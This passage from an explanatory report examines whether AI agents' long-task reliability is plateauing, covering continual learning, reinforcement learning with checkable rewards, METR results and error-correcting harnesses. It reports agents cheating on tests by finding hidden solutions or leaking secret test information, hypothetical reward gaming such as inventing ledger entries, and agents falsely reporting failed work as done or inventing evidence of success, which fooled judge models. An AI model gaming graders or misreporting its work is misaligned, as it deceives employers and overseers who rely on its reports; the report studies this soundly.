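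*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by training it further on a company's own documents and past work. This comes closest to how a person learns. Patel thought that reinforcement learning of this kind would need a custom-built training exercise for every small part of an editor's job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that AI learning differs from human learning only in degree. A person notices when work goes well or badly and adjusts, and an AI could do the same with its own feedback. Greenblatt conceded that AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work and needed far more examples to learn from each mistake, but said that they were improving at both. Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

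Another commenter expected a clumsier version first, in which a developer retrains its model weekly, and later daily, on data from real jobs. This would still count as a current architecture, since the weights stay fixed between updates. If the updates came often enough and didn't damage the model's other skills, the lack of continual learning could matter much less.

Notes and training can work together. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on AI memory, gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to teach them which notes to read and when to check the original source. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes. Engram has a commercial interest in this finding, but the result suggests that models struggle with notes partly because they lack practice in using them.

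### Up to forty tasks without a reset

Froger and colleagues' sessions test more directly whether agents benefit from experience. An agent that has already fixed thirty problems in a codebase ought to have an advantage on the next one.

In one long session, the agents became quicker but not clearly more accurate. On the software problems, all three models looked at 24% to 32% fewer files than in fresh sessions and began editing sooner. Across both benchmarks they wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens. On GAIA2 this drop began with the second task, long before the context window was nearly full. No model scored clearly higher in one long session than in fresh ones when both used the standard 200,000-token window, and on GAIA2 there was no clear link between a task's place in the sequence and the change in its result. The benchmarks may understate the benefit of experience, because their designers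 wrote each task to stand alone.

The agents also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average score on the software problems hardly changed, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. The share of tasks solved in every attempt fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, while the share solved at least once barely changed.

One cause may be that agents reuse their own work without checking it. In one session, an agent wrote a short program that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The program stayed in its home folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks, still assuming that nobody has more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs with programs of this general kind, runs succeeded 77% of the time when the program had a fixed stopping point and 87% of the time when it checked whether it had fetched everything. This doesn't prove that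 the fixed stopping point caused the failures, since the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

A failed pilot run showed how fast an agent can learn within a session. The researchers had set up the software test incorrectly, leaving hidden records that contained the official solutions. The agents found these records during the early tasks and used them to cheat, reaching a 100% success rate by the third task. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent an agent from learning a useful trick from earlier tasks.

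### Training agents inside long sessions

Most reinforcement learning for agents starts each task with an empty history, so the models get little practice at working in a long session. Froger and colleagues changed this for Muse Glimmer-30B with a method they call sequential reinforcement learning:

1. The untrained agent works through a series of tasks until its history exceeds roughly 100,000 tokens. The researchers save the whole state at that point, including the agent's mistakes, since it succeeds at only about a quarter of these tasks.
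2. From the saved state, the model makes eight separate attempts at the next six tasks, without a reset between them.
3. The reward for each task depends mostly on its own result and partly on the average result of the tasks after it. An agent that leaves behind a faulty program therefore loses some reward later.
4. The training strengthens whatever the model did in the better attempts, including how it wrote its summaries.

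The model learned much more from the same tasks when they came after a long history. Its average reward started much lower and rose by 91%. When it practised the tasks one at a time from an empty history, its average reward rose by 3%, because it could already do most of what they required.

All the training tasks were of the smartphone type. The researchers then tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, which it had not seen in this training:

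| Extra training | Solved in fresh sessions | Solved in one long session | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Single tasks, empty history | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, empty history | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Single tasks, long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, long history (the full method) | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. Putting six tasks in a row added less than a point of accuracy, but it reduced output tokens by 21% to 41% across the three test sets. The full method also restored some of the checking the model had been skipping. In long sessions, the model spent 2.7 turns per problem running tests, up from about 1.1.

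This is evidence that poor performance in long sessions is not a fixed property of transformers. Presenting the training tasks differently closed more than two thirds of the gap, using the same network and keeping its weights fixed during the test. However, the experiment covered only one fairly small model. It also taught the model to cope with long histories in general, which is different from learning and retaining a particular firm's habits.

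### Networks whose memory changes during use

Some researchers want to build lasting memory into the network itself. Titans, a design from Google Research first published at the end of 2024, combines ordinary attention over recent text with a second, much smaller network that acts as long-term memory. The smaller network's weights keep changing while the model reads.

For each new piece of text, the model produces a *key*, which works like a label, and a *value*, which is the content to store under it. The memory network tries to predict the value from the key. If it predicts badly, the text is surprising, and the network's weights change more. In simplified form, the update is

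S_new = η × S_old − θ × (gradient of the prediction error)

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

M is the memory network's weights. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases the prediction error, so subtracting it improves the prediction. θ sets how much a surprise changes the weights, η sets how much of a recent surprise carries over to the text that follows, and α sets how much old memory fades. The model calculates all three from the text as it processes it. To recall something, the model feeds a query into the memory network and combines the output with the output of attention over the recent text.

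In Google's tests, Titans could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. It also did better than GPT-4, a far larger but now old model, on a benchmark where the facts needed for an answer are scattered through a very long text.

Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from the same group, extends the idea to memories that update at different speeds. In its test design, Hope, some parts of the network update often so they can hold recent details, while others update rarely so they can preserve what keeps recurring. Hope predicted text somewhat better than ordinary transformers of the same size.

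These experiments used small networks, with up to 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion for Hope. Kimi K2.5, one of the open models that Khanal and colleagues tested, has about a trillion weights, so the results are weak evidence of how either design would perform in a frontier model. They also mostly concern memory for a long text, and remembering two million tokens does not necessarily make an agent better at its job.

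If a design like this did give agents lasting skills, it would count as a new architecture under the definition used here, so its success would not refute a plateau in the current one. The design would also make reliability harder to establish. A company can test an agent with fixed weights repeatedly and expect the same model the next day, but if the weights changed with every job, it would have to keep testing because the agent could pick up bad habits as well as good ones.

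## Why training favours work that can be checked automatically

An agent whose weights stay fixed during use must get most of its skill from training. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which needs a program that can score every attempt. Such programs are fairly easy to write for code and mathematics, but hard for most office work. This gives critics a reason to expect a partial plateau, in which agents' performance on tasks that require judgment lags behind.

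### How a score changes the model

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The model gets a faulty program and makes eight separate attempts to fix it. Another program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a 1 if they all pass and a 0 if any fail. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. In one common method, each attempt then changes the weights in proportion to

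(score − average score) × (the direction that makes this attempt more likely)

The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the two successes and a little less likely to write what it wrote in the six failures. The developer repeats this with thousands of other problems.

The score doesn't show which part of an attempt mattered. If a successful attempt to fix a bug included reading many irrelevant files, training reinforces that reading along with the fix. Good choices stand out only over many attempts, because they occur more often in successes than in failures.

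Code and mathematics suit this method. The check takes seconds, a failed attempt harms nobody, and the next attempt can start from the same state. Passing the tests is also close to what the user wants.

In a monthly close, a program can easily check whether two ledgers agree. But the law firm's ledgers agreed even though $23,500 of fees was in the wrong place. A reward for matching ledgers would have strengthened the behaviour that missed the error. Mercor's accountants had to write more than 2,000 criteria just to grade such work properly for a test. With other work, the result comes too late. A firm may need a year to find out whether it chose the right supplier, and it can't go back and try seven others.

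### One bit per attempt

Long tasks have a further problem, which information theory can put a number on. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 |
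| 1% or 99% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 |

At a 1% success rate, another failure provides little information, and it takes about 12 attempts to get one bit. In the eight-attempt method, all eight attempts would fail 92% of the time. Every score would then equal the average, so the weights wouldn't change.

The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. A week-long project and a one-line sum both give at most one bit.

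In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord bases an argument about the future of AI training on how little information reinforcement learning (RL) provides for the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model guesses the next token and immediately gets the right answer. Specifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token adds about three bits for most of pretraining. In RL, a right-or-wrong grade on the final answer adds at most one bit per attempt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition maths problem, and a later version wrote 23,000, which works out to less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed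 a million tokens per attempt. Pretraining would then provide on the order of a million times more information for the same amount of computation.

*Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, separates two causes:

bits per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × bits per attempt

Long tasks lower the first factor and low success rates lower the second, so their effects multiply. With a million tokens per attempt and a 1% success rate, the gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining grows from about 3 million to nearly 40 million.

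Reinforcement learning has clearly worked, and Ord guessed that it does so by making a model much better at the tasks it is trained on without improving it broadly. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers nearly everything people have written about, and it gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expected fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning took over, and thought a high score on a targeted benchmark would mean less than it used to.

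According to a footnote in the essay, the table is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time gets as little information from each attempt as one that almost always fails. The final gains in reliability needed for unsupervised work may therefore be the slowest to train, even on tasks a program can check.

Reinforcement learning also needs very large increases in computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that a model typically needs 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning to gain as much as it would from 100 times more computation when answering. Developers could make such increases in training at first because they started from almost nothing. Ord expected them to become impractical soon, leaving longer and more expensive reasoning as the main source of improvement.

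### Ways to get more out of each attempt

The ratio overstates the problem, as Ord partly concedes. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Predicting the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of very little use, while finding out whether a repair worked is nearly always useful. A pretrained model also has most of the knowledge it needs. If it can already try a thousand different approaches to a job, picking the best one takes only about ten bits.

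Developers can also make the score more informative, for example by giving partial credit, ideally from a rubric like the accountants' criteria. Fourteen yes-or-no criteria could carry up to 14 bits, though less in practice because criteria overlap. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Partial credit can also reward flawed work. The agent that missed the law firm's error still met nearly half of the task's criteria, and training on that score could have reinforced its approach.

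Where no one can write a program to apply the rubric, another model can act as the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train one for philosophical arguments, which have no answer key. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on arguments that experts had rated, and it got better at rejecting weak ones written by other models. The improvement carried over to rewritten arguments, which is some evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to ignore features of style that had fooled it before. Judge models had also filtered the weak arguments before they entered the dataset, so these tended to be arguments that judges overrate. Training an agent on a judge's scores would select for such arguments much more strongly, because the agent would be rewarded for every argument the judge overrated.

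A developer can also start with easier tasks and lengthen them as the model improves, which keeps the success rate near 50% and the information from each attempt near one bit. This works only if skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. Zhao's arithmetic chains and the long-session training by Froger and colleagues suggest it carries over imperfectly, so training probably has to include long tasks at some point.

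### Where progress has sped up

If training favours checkable work, progress on that work should have accelerated when reinforcement learning did. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked which best predicted the later results. On three of the measures (METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and Epoch's general capabilities index), two straight lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

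The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though its models write code and a program scores the result. Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on WeirdML's setting, in which models get only five tries to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The speed-up may therefore depend more on what developers train models to do than on what a computer could check. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

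The study is weaker evidence of a split than it first appears. It didn't measure performance on judgment tasks, so it couldn't show whether progress on them also sped up. It also can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the speed-up it found, because in the same few months models began to write out their reasoning and developers began to use more computation for each answer.

### METR's judgment tasks

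In its original time-horizon paper, METR listed automatic scoring as one of five systematic differences between its tasks and real work, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore includes work that people have to assess, in an attempt to measure what Epoch could not.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. METR's own assessment is more positive, rating the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both descriptions can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. METR's ratings show improvement over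 the year rather than a plateau, but the scale is too coarse to show how fast the models are improving.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), since METR (2026) used LMCA to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Redwood Research built LMCA on the idea that experts who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether an argument for it is good. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has 560 positions, on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* describes an early version, in which positions range from one line to an essay of many pages. Experts rate each argument overall and on six narrower criteria, such as whether it is correct and whether it attacks something central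 to the position.

A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. A score of 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that rated every argument ten points too high could still score 1, so the test measures how well a model ranks arguments, not whether its standards are strict enough. The experts' ratings are also noisy, because the dataset has only about one and a half ratings per argument. Newsroom America gives no figures for the gap between models and people, so the gap could be small or large.

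METR's other tests in 2026 show a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On an open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that could rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment or a good model of an opponent. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

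These comparisons don't show the effect of checkability alone, because the open-ended tasks also differ from the software tasks in subject, difficulty and grading standard. There are also few open-ended tasks. METR's progress report drew on eight, from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

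### When gaming the grader looks like skill

High scores on checkable tasks can also exaggerate what an agent can do. An attempt that passes the tests without doing the work gets the same reward as one that does the work, so training strengthens both. If a benchmark uses a similar grader, the trick raises the benchmark score too.

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which it cheated. The prompts in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats.

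Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and tricks the grader on half of the rest, so it scores 80% on the benchmark. At work it still solves only 60%, and the employer can't easily tell the faked 20% from finished work because the agent has learned to make failures look like successes. In bookkeeping, an agent rewarded for making ledgers agree could learn to invent an entry that cancels any difference between them. That entry would pass an automatic check for differences, but an auditor would find that it was invented.

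Better graders can catch known tricks, and METR's reviewers read through runs to find new ones. Tricks are harder to detect in judgment tasks, where nobody has a correct answer to compare with and the easiest thing for a model to learn may be how to write a persuasive report.

### Not yet, or never?

The gap between chatbots' performance on checkable work and on work that needs judgment has two possible explanations. Developers may have trained first on what was cheapest to grade, in which case judgment should improve once they pay for better grading. Or this kind of training may be unable to teach judgment at all, because the feedback is too sparse, too slow and too easy to game.

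Knowing whether skill transfers from one kind of work to the other would help decide between them, but the results from 2026 are mixed. The smartphone training by Froger and colleagues also helped with software problems, so a habit learned in one domain can help in another, but a program could check both kinds of task. Results on WeirdML suggest that gains sometimes don't even reach unfamiliar kinds of programming. Mythos 5 got better at hard software problems and still chose the wrong measures of success in open-ended research. Models have improved on METR's evaluation-design task, which requires real judgment, but developers may have trained them directly on similar work, so the gain could come from transfer or from practice. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a model only on checkable tasks, then have experts rate its judgment against that of an otherwise identical model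 without telling them which was which.

It is also unclear whether checkability explains the gap between strong and weak performance. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examined records of METR's runs to find out why agents are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of the explanations it tested. This is weak evidence about checkability, though, because METR's time-horizon tasks all had automatic scoring, so there was no uncheckable work to compare them with.

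On balance, the evidence suggests that models have not yet learned the kinds of judgment that an expert can assess by reading the result, but could be trained to. Work that can't be checked automatically can become checkable if someone pays for expert ratings. Philosophical arguments had no automatic score until experts rated more than a thousand of them, and now a program can score them. Companies could do the same with accounting memos, legal advice or research proposals. Anthropic says that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof, but it now has three benchmarks for such reasoning, and a developer can train towards whatever it can measure. However, this may prove expensive, which would still support the idea of an economic plateau.

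The case for "never" is stronger for decisions that can only be judged much later, such as which research programme to fund or whether to trust a supplier. Training on expert ratings would teach an agent to choose what experts approve of, and the experts may be wrong. People also get slow feedback on these decisions, but they seem to need far fewer examples than reinforcement learning does. Employers also most need a dependable agent for this kind of work. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that users need a higher success rate when success is hard to verify and failure has serious consequences. Software engineers can tolerate an agent that often fails, because their tests will usually catch the failures.

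## Software that catches and repairs a model's errors

The engineering reply to the plateau hypothesis is that a system can be more reliable than the model inside it. Memory chips and network links, for example, sometimes flip or lose bits, but error-correcting codes repair the damage so well that programmers treat the hardware as perfect. If software could do the same for a language model, companies might be able to trust agents with long tasks before the models stop making mistakes.

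### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which most models in Apple's experiment failed before nine disks. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They ran it with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning.

1. The software splits the job into single moves. Each call to the model contains the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history.
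2. The prompt also contains the strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The model replies with a move and the resulting position.
3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies tend to come from muddled reasoning.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other, then uses the winning position in the next call.

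Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This holds for every such pair, so the chance that the right answer wins is

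1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting every move right is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. For a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move goes wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

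Each one-vote increase in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer. The average number of votes per move is about k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the chance that a single vote is correct. Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore adds only a third more votes, while the chance of success rises from 34% to 99%. Voting can keep compounding errors under control even in long tasks, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

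The actual model was more than 99% accurate, with roughly one error per thousand replies of normal length. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without a wrong move. They did this only once, but at that error rate the formula gives a success probability of about 99.9%.

### What voting needs

The subtasks have to be tiny. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would almost never get all of them right, and the votes would be spread over many different answers. The job would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call, according to the paper's cost formula.

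Somebody also has to know the plan in advance. The researchers put the strategy in every prompt to test execution separately from planning. But once somebody knows the strategy, a few lines of ordinary code can carry it out faster and without errors. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the researchers let the agents decide how to split the problem, and voting still raised accuracy to 100% with five-digit numbers and about 95% with six-digit ones. That result is encouraging, but splitting up a company's monthly close is much harder.

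The requirement that errors be independent is the hardest to meet. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But one move in the full run, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model kept reading one list from the wrong end, so it tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg. The wrong replies gave the resulting position in two different ways, which helped by splitting their votes.

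*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to the checkers puzzle from Apple's experiment, using OpenAI's o4-mini. The method failed with 12 checkers on each side, a puzzle that takes only 168 moves. The model almost never erred on most of these moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10.

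Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to 13 checkers by having it play eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that the effects of a bad move could show up. They also found that different models make errors on largely different moves, which suggests that having several models vote together could help.

On questions that require knowledge, mixing models has helped much less. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5%, so no vote among the models could have solved those problems. Seventeen is a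 small number, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result, but if the models' errors were independent, a pool that includes the leading models would almost never fail together on even one problem.

Programming has the same problem. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), each model made five attempts at each of 50 tasks. GPT-5 submitted five wrong patches on 19 tasks, Llama 4 on 33 and Gemini on four. These wrong patches resembled one another much more than those on tasks where a model sometimes succeeded, so the model was probably misreading the task in the same way each time. Even when most attempts are right, counting votes is hard because two correct programs rarely look alike. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five attempts improved results on a programming test by only two percentage points.

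### Audits, rewinding and crash recovery

Most harness designs from 2026 therefore don't rely on voting. They look at what the agent has actually done and try to repair it.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of what the task requires and sets one subtask at a time. An executor does each subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the files and the screen but not change them, then checks the result. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor reported.

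In one test, the agent had to use LibreOffice, a word processor, to fix the heading styles in a document. In the ordinary harness, it edited the file directly, stopped once the headings looked right, and scored zero for ignoring the required method. In the new harness, it used the word processor, the auditor checked the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the agent scored 0.89.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves an agent's context and files before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, and the software restores everything to that moment and adds a note about what went wrong. In a test that started from 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30%, compared with 8% when the agent carried on without it. The software has to restore the context and files together. When it restored only the context, the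 success rate on the paper's benchmark was 44%, lower than the 62% without any rewinding.

| Harness | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench (mixed desktop and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% |
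| AgentRewind | GPT-5.4 | MettleBench (engineering assignments) | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 78.7% | 83.1% |

These gains are large for changes that don't alter the model's weights, but some of the comparisons make the harness look more effective than it is. On OSWorld, the "before" figure is the benchmark's official result for a simpler way of operating the computer, so the audits may not explain the whole gain. Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench themselves. After each submission, a hidden program reported the first requirement the agent had failed, and the agent could keep trying until it failed the same requirement five times in a row. A bookkeeping agent has no such program to identify errors in its December close.

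The extra checking can also cost money. LongHorizon-Harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary harness on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Stronger models seem to need less checking. On a set of 17 game tasks, the new harness tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third, and both models scored higher.

*Durable execution* lets a program recover when the computer running it crashes. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning, but uses the recorded results of completed steps instead of repeating them.

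A crash can still make the agent pay twice if it comes after the agent has sent a payment but before the software has recorded it. *Why Long-Running AI Agents Break in Production* (tianpan.co, 2025) explains that the usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If the bank receives the same label again, it returns the original result without making another payment.

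Durable execution seems to have no benchmark score comparable to those in the table, but it matters for long jobs. If a server restarts at random about once a week, a three-week job has only a 5% chance of finishing without an interruption. Durable execution can remove nearly all of that risk, but it doesn't correct bad decisions. If a model orders the wrong part, durable execution will restore that order after a crash.

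### Where repair fails

Software can repair an error only if something detects it, and agents are poor at detecting their own errors. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 programming projects, each a series of 5 to 15 large requests, or steps, in which the agent had to build on its own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 18.5% of its attempts at whole projects and 57% of the individual steps. Across all the models, agents reported 52% of the failed steps as complete without mentioning any problem. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, so the agents were rarely short of time.

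Many of these agents tested their work against their own understanding of the request, so if an agent had misread the specification, its tests would confirm the misreading. In successful runs, agents tended to check their work against something independent. In one project on encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 found the standard test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed, while in a failed run Gemini 4 Argon tested its program against only one other implementation.

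A second model can check the work, but it may be fooled too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that said they had completed a request when the database showed otherwise. These false reports made up nearly half of all failures on airline and retail tasks. Five other models then judged the transcripts. Given one false report and one true one, even the best judge would pick out the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. False reports made up only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness also checks results independently, by inspecting the files instead of trusting the executor's report.

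Even an auditor with full access can make the same mistakes as the executor. In the main experiments by Ma and colleagues, all three roles used the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes if they come from the same developer or are more accurate, so this problem could grow as models improve. The agent that checked the law firm's ledgers took a zero balance as proof that nothing needed moving, and an auditor that reasoned the same way would have approved the work. A simple program that lists every unopened document would not depend on that assumption, but someone would have to think of writing it.

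Some actions can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake immediately. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace, but it can't recall an email. According to tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026), a new entry in a software team's issue tracker is trivial to undo, a discount is only partly reversible, and a message to a customer is permanent. Accountants can reverse most ledger entries, so mistakes in a monthly close are fairly easy to fix, but mistaken payments to suppliers are not. A harness can hold risky actions until a person approves them, but then the agent is no longer working unsupervised.

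Some goals are too vague to test. MettleBench has 640 automatic checks for its 82 tasks, but an instruction such as "find us a better supplier" can't be checked automatically until someone decides how to weigh price against delivery times and the supplier's risk of bankruptcy. For a one-off job, writing the checks could take as long as doing the work.

### Do long autonomous runs fail silently?

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that agents are so unlikely to work reliably alone for days that people who report such runs have usually overlooked failures. Gorman says that *mutation testing*, which plants deliberate bugs in a program to see whether its tests detect them, usually reveals a high chance that the code is broken without anyone realising. The agent then builds on the broken code and the damage spreads. Gorman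 concludes that nobody has shown reliable long-run autonomy, and that there are good reasons to think nobody ever will "with this or any similar technology".

The evidence for this is uneven. Gorman links to a list of sources, *AI Software Development* on Codemanship's Blog, which mixes peer-reviewed studies with unreviewed industry ones and a blog post. Gorman's own examples are a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in experiments at Cursor and Anthropic. Gorman says they "didn't work", but two months earlier had said that an agent-built browser "kind-of sort-of" works.

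Like the results from Zeng and colleagues and from Advani, other studies support the central claim that agents often fail silently. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that agents invented evidence of success in 26% of failed command-line runs, typically once recovery had become impossible. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more innocent-looking case in which an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong place and reported "Done".

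There is also some evidence that errors cause failures in later steps. In Zeng and colleagues' projects, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. But the same pattern would appear if some projects were harder than others, even if no errors carried over. The researchers have not yet tested agents with each step starting from correct code, which would separate the two explanations.

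The prediction that nobody will ever succeed has much weaker support. The rate of silent failure varies widely between models, which suggests it isn't a fixed property of the technology. In Advani's customer-service data, false reports made up 13% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 admitted to gaps in 68% of its failed steps, while no model from outside Anthropic did so in more than 37%. Opus 5.5 also completed some whole projects in which every step involved hours of work, and hidden tests confirmed the results, though this falls short of reliable autonomy.

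Gorman (2026) also points out, in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, that going from 90% to 99% reliability means making ten times fewer errors, and says that each further tenfold reduction is as hard as the last. In the formula for voting, too, each tenfold reduction takes the same number of extra votes, about half a vote per step for a model that is right 99% of the time. So the disagreement is about how much work each reduction takes. It takes very little if errors are independent and easy to compare, but may be too expensive if an expert has to find every remaining error. Gorman expects the cheapest arrangement to keep a person involved, which is plausible for most software today.

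### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The harness counts as part of the current architecture. If a harness made agents reliable at some kind of work without needing a person to audit each job, it would therefore refute the plateau hypothesis for that work.

The million-move run refutes the simplest argument for a hard ceiling, that any fixed error rate must eventually make a long task fail. A hard ceiling could still exist for steps that a model nearly always gets wrong. Voting makes errors on those steps even more likely, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can reveal a wrong result but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

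The economic version of the plateau hypothesis is harder to refute. Software that checks a monthly accounting close won't help with a contract negotiation, so companies may have to build and maintain separate checks for each kind of work. The expense is easy to justify for a task that thousands of firms repeat every month. But for the many office tasks that someone does only once, in one firm, the software could work well and still cost more than an employee.

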